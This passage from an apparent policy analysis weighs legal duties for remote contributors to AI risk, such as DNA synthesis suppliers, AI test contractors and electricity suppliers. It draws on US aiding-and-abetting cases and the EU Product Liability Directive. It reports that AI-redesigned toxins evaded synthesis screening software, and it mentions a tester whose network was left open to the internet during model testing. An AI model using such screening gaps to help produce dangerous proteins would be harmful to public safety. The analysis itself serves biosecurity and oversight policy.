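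The check does not depend on how the customer obtained the design or how much compute anyone used. The supplier sees the same sequence whether it came from a large chatbot, a textbook, or one of the narrow biological models that compute thresholds mostly miss.

Screening software can miss dangerous proteins because it checks for resemblance to known ones. AI tools for protein design can propose a protein whose sequence differs from a known toxin's but which may still do the same thing. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on computers with four companies in the synthesis industry, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used AI tools to redesign toxins and other proteins of concern, then ran the new sequences through the screening software, which failed to detect thousands of them.

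The companies then updated the software. In a second trial it caught 97% of the sequences judged most dangerous, GlobalSpec reports. This figure applies to one set of computer-generated variants and is not the chance of stopping a real attacker. The researchers did not test whether the redesigned proteins would work, and many probably would not, so the 3% the software missed may include few real threats. But someone with better design tools might produce variants that the updated software does not recognise. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that two of four updated tools also reliably recognised short fragments and that upgrades improved the other two.

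The researchers found a gap, warned the companies and helped to close it before they published. A screening duty can allow for such repairs if it requires suppliers to keep up with the best available software rather than use a fixed test. The EU, by contrast, needs a formal legal act to change its compute threshold.

### Where screening is compulsory

Screening was voluntary at first. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers, adopted common standards in 2009, and the US health department issued the first national framework a year later, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a research programme on detecting AI-enabled biological threats. Governments have since moved towards making screening compulsory, but slowly and in different ways.

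| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House screening framework of 2024 | A condition on purchases with federal research money, which a 2025 order told officials to revise or replace |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Would make screening compulsory, but only once Parliament and the Council adopt it |

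The American framework puts its duty on the buyer. Researchers with federal funding must order from suppliers that screen, so a supplier that does not screen loses those customers but can still legally sell to others. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left suppliers and universities unsure which version to follow.

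A condition on public funding works well for university laboratories, but it does not bind a private buyer with bad intentions, the person the screening is meant to catch. Such a buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen. A duty on every supplier to screen would make that harder within one country, but orders can cross borders, so importers would need rules too.

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, wants the makers of these machines to screen their customers as synthesis companies do, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). He pointed to a 2023 executive order that encouraged this, apparently Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked ten months before the article appeared.

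### When American courts hold a helper responsible

Test contractors and DNA suppliers are both some distance from the harm, and lawmakers need a way to decide how distant a contributor can be and still have a duty. Courts face a similar question when a victim sues somebody who helped a wrongdoer.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts. An American statute makes a person liable for aiding and abetting an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew the group used their services, and those services probably helped it.

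The US Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Under this test, the more help a defendant gave, the weaker the evidence of intent may be. The platforms had treated the terrorists like a billion other users, and nothing tied their services closely to the nightclub attack. Their main failing was not removing the group's accounts, and the Court found no general duty to do so.

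The Court drew the test partly from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a court held a woman liable for a killing her partner committed during a burglary, although she had not known about it. She had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his business in stolen goods. The work was ordinary, but she had done it for years for one criminal enterprise. The case against a typist with hundreds of clients would have been much weaker.

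*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied the same test to a supply chain. Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal law shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, with an exception for makers that knowingly violate gun laws. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided the dealers' illegal sales.

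The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and most manufacturers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers. Their failure to impose stricter rules on dealers was not enough to make them liable. The Court contrasted them with the drug company in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which had sold one doctor far more morphine than any legitimate practice could use and had encouraged the purchases with discounts.

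These rulings protect general-purpose services, but the test also gives suppliers a reason to keep few records and ask few questions, since they are then less likely to know about a particular crime. Export law handles this better because a seller who avoids the facts cannot plead ignorance.

### Liability without knowledge in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harms caused by defects, regardless of what they knew or whether they took reasonable care. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, but free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

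Liability also extends along the supply chain. If a company builds a faulty navigation program into a delivery robot and the robot injures someone, the victim can claim from both the robot's maker and the program's maker. The program's maker has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or in the robot maker's instructions. Importers can be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU.

The conditions are narrower for an online platform, which is liable only if it lets consumers buy from traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, was the supplier. Even then, it can escape liability by identifying a responsible company within a month of the victim's request. A site that only hosts other people's models will usually fall outside this rule, though it may have other duties as a host.

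The directive applies to a broad range of parties but compensates only a narrow range of harms: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, and damage to property used exclusively for work is not covered. The table compares the two approaches.

| Actor | Liable for aiding and abetting under the American test? | Liable under the EU directive? |
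|---|---|---|
| Test contractor that leaves a network open by mistake | No, because it did not knowingly help anyone do wrong | Probably not, if the victims are companies |
| DNA supplier that fills a harmful order without screening it | Probably not, if it treats all customers alike | Probably not, because DNA made as ordered has no defect |
| DNA supplier that ignores a clear match from a suspicious customer | Possibly, as in the morphine case | Probably not, for the same reason |
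| Electricity supplier whose customer trains a dangerous model | No | No, though it may be liable if a faulty supply burns down a house |

The last row is plausible because the directive expressly lists electricity as a product. It makes the supplier liable for defective electricity but leaves the customer responsible for harmful uses of electricity that has no defect.

Neither approach does much about the two contributors in this section, but that is not a strong reason to leave them without duties. Liability can make one company pay for an entire disaster, so courts have reason to demand a close connection between the company and the harm. But a duty to run a check may cost a few dollars. For example, banks have to identify their customers, even though nobody regards every bank as an accomplice to money laundering.

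### Four criteria for reach

The cases and the two examples suggest four things to ask about a remote contributor: what it can know, whether it can prevent the harm, how easily a wrongdoer or client could replace it, and how much the duty would burden innocent users.

| | Test contractor | DNA supplier | Electricity supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can know | Whether its test network reaches the internet | The sequence and the customer | How much power a customer uses, and when |
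| Whether it can prevent the harm | Yes, by closing the connection or stopping the run | Yes, by refusing the order | Only by cutting off the whole site |
| How easily others can replace it | Few firms do this work, but developers can test in-house | Easily if some suppliers do not screen, otherwise with difficulty | Easily for a laptop, with difficulty for a data centre |
| What the duty costs innocent users | Slower tests | Delays and some wrongly refused orders | Monitoring of every home and business |

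The case for placing a duty on the contractor is strong because it was well placed to know about the problem and prevent it. Irregular only had to know whether its own network was connected to the internet, not predict what a model would do, and it says it corrected the problem in a day. The difficulty is that such contractors are hard to replace. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) cites a report that only a small number of organisations can run advanced tests of this kind. A regulator could easily supervise so few organisations, but if the duties became too heavy, developers might test more of their models themselves, and the public would lose an independent check.

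The criteria work together, and a simple calculation shows how. Let *n* be the number of harmful attempts a year and *h* the harm each would do. Let *k* be the chance that the contributor recognises an attempt, *s* the chance that it can then stop it, and *r* the chance that the wrongdoer succeeds by going elsewhere. If *N* is the number of ordinary transactions and *c* the cost of checking each, the duty is worth having when:

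*n* × *k* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *h* > *N* × *c*

The terms on the left are multiplied together, so a very low value for any one of them makes the duty nearly useless, even if the others are high. The figures below are invented, and both columns assume one harmful attempt every ten years.

| Invented example | DNA suppliers | Electricity suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognising an attempt (*k*) | 90% | 0.1% |
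| Chance of stopping it once recognised (*s*) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the wrongdoer cannot go elsewhere (1 − *r*) | 80% | 10% |
| Share of attempts prevented | 65% | 0.009% |
| Yearly cost of checks at $5 each | $5 million (1 million orders) | $500 million (100 million customers) |
| Harm per attempt needed to justify the duty | $77 million | $56 trillion |

A serious epidemic could easily do more than $77 million of damage. The corresponding figure for electricity is about half the world's yearly economic output. If only 20% of the people a DNA supplier turned away gave up, because most could buy from another supplier that did not screen, screening would prevent 16% of attempts instead of 65%. This is the best argument for covering all suppliers at once.

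The formula leaves out harms that are hard to value in money, such as a researcher's loss of privacy. It also assumes a deliberate wrongdoer. For an accident like the ones at Irregular, *r* would instead measure how often a client moved to a less careful tester.

### The objection that everyone enables something

Every AI developer depends on electricity companies, banks, landlords, canteen cooks, and the universities that trained its engineers. If contributing to a risk were enough to create a duty, all of them would have one. The Supreme Court worried in *Taamneh* that similar reasoning could make phone and email companies liable for their customers' crimes.

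The objection is valid against any rule based on causation alone. The four criteria exclude most of these contributors because they require more than a contribution. A cook at an AI company knows nothing about a training run, could not stop it by refusing to work, and would be easy to replace. A university has some idea of what its graduates may do, but it cannot supervise them for the rest of their careers.

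A more serious version of the objection is that what an actor knows can change. DNA suppliers recognise dangerous orders because they bought software that looks for them. A legislature could likewise order electricity companies to install equipment that tries to detect AI training, and then argue that the companies were in a position to know. The first criterion would then justify almost any amount of surveillance. To prevent this, lawmakers have to count the burdens of acquiring the knowledge under the fourth criterion, including the loss of privacy for innocent customers.

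Even expensive monitoring of electricity use would reveal little. By the earlier estimate, about 4,900 H100s drawing 3.4 megawatts could perform 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. A factory can use that much power, and a data centre that streams films may look similar from outside. An electricity supplier will know about a site that needs hundreds of megawatts, because the supplier has to build the connection. Requiring suppliers to report such connections would add little work, but the regulator would learn only where to ask questions, and would still need answers from the data centre's operator.

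Contributors with no duty to investigate can still have a duty to respond. If police give an electricity supplier a court order about one building, or a bank receives a specific warning about a customer, the company learns the relevant fact without monitoring anyone. Such duties can reach very remote actors because they place almost no burden on everyone else.

The Irregular cases illustrate another drawback of spreading duties widely. Anthropic and its contractor could each have checked the internet connection, but neither discovered the fault because of a misunderstanding between them. Adding a third party with the same vague responsibility might have made it easier for each to assume that another had done the check. A better rule would name one party for each check. For example, the tester could certify the network, and the developer could confirm that it had received the certificate before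 handing over a model without its usual safeguards.

The makers of benchtop synthesisers are a harder case than the contractor or the electricity company. A maker can identify the buyer at the time of sale but does not see what the machine later produces. It could send every sequence to its own servers for screening, but this would expose laboratories' confidential research and fail whenever the machine was offline. It could also build the screening software into the machine, but a determined owner might disable it. Checking the buyer and installing the software would place little burden on honest laboratories and would stop some misuse. A duty to monitor every machine for as long as it runs would be much harder to justify, particularly while many laboratories can still order the same DNA from a supplier that has no legal duty to screen.
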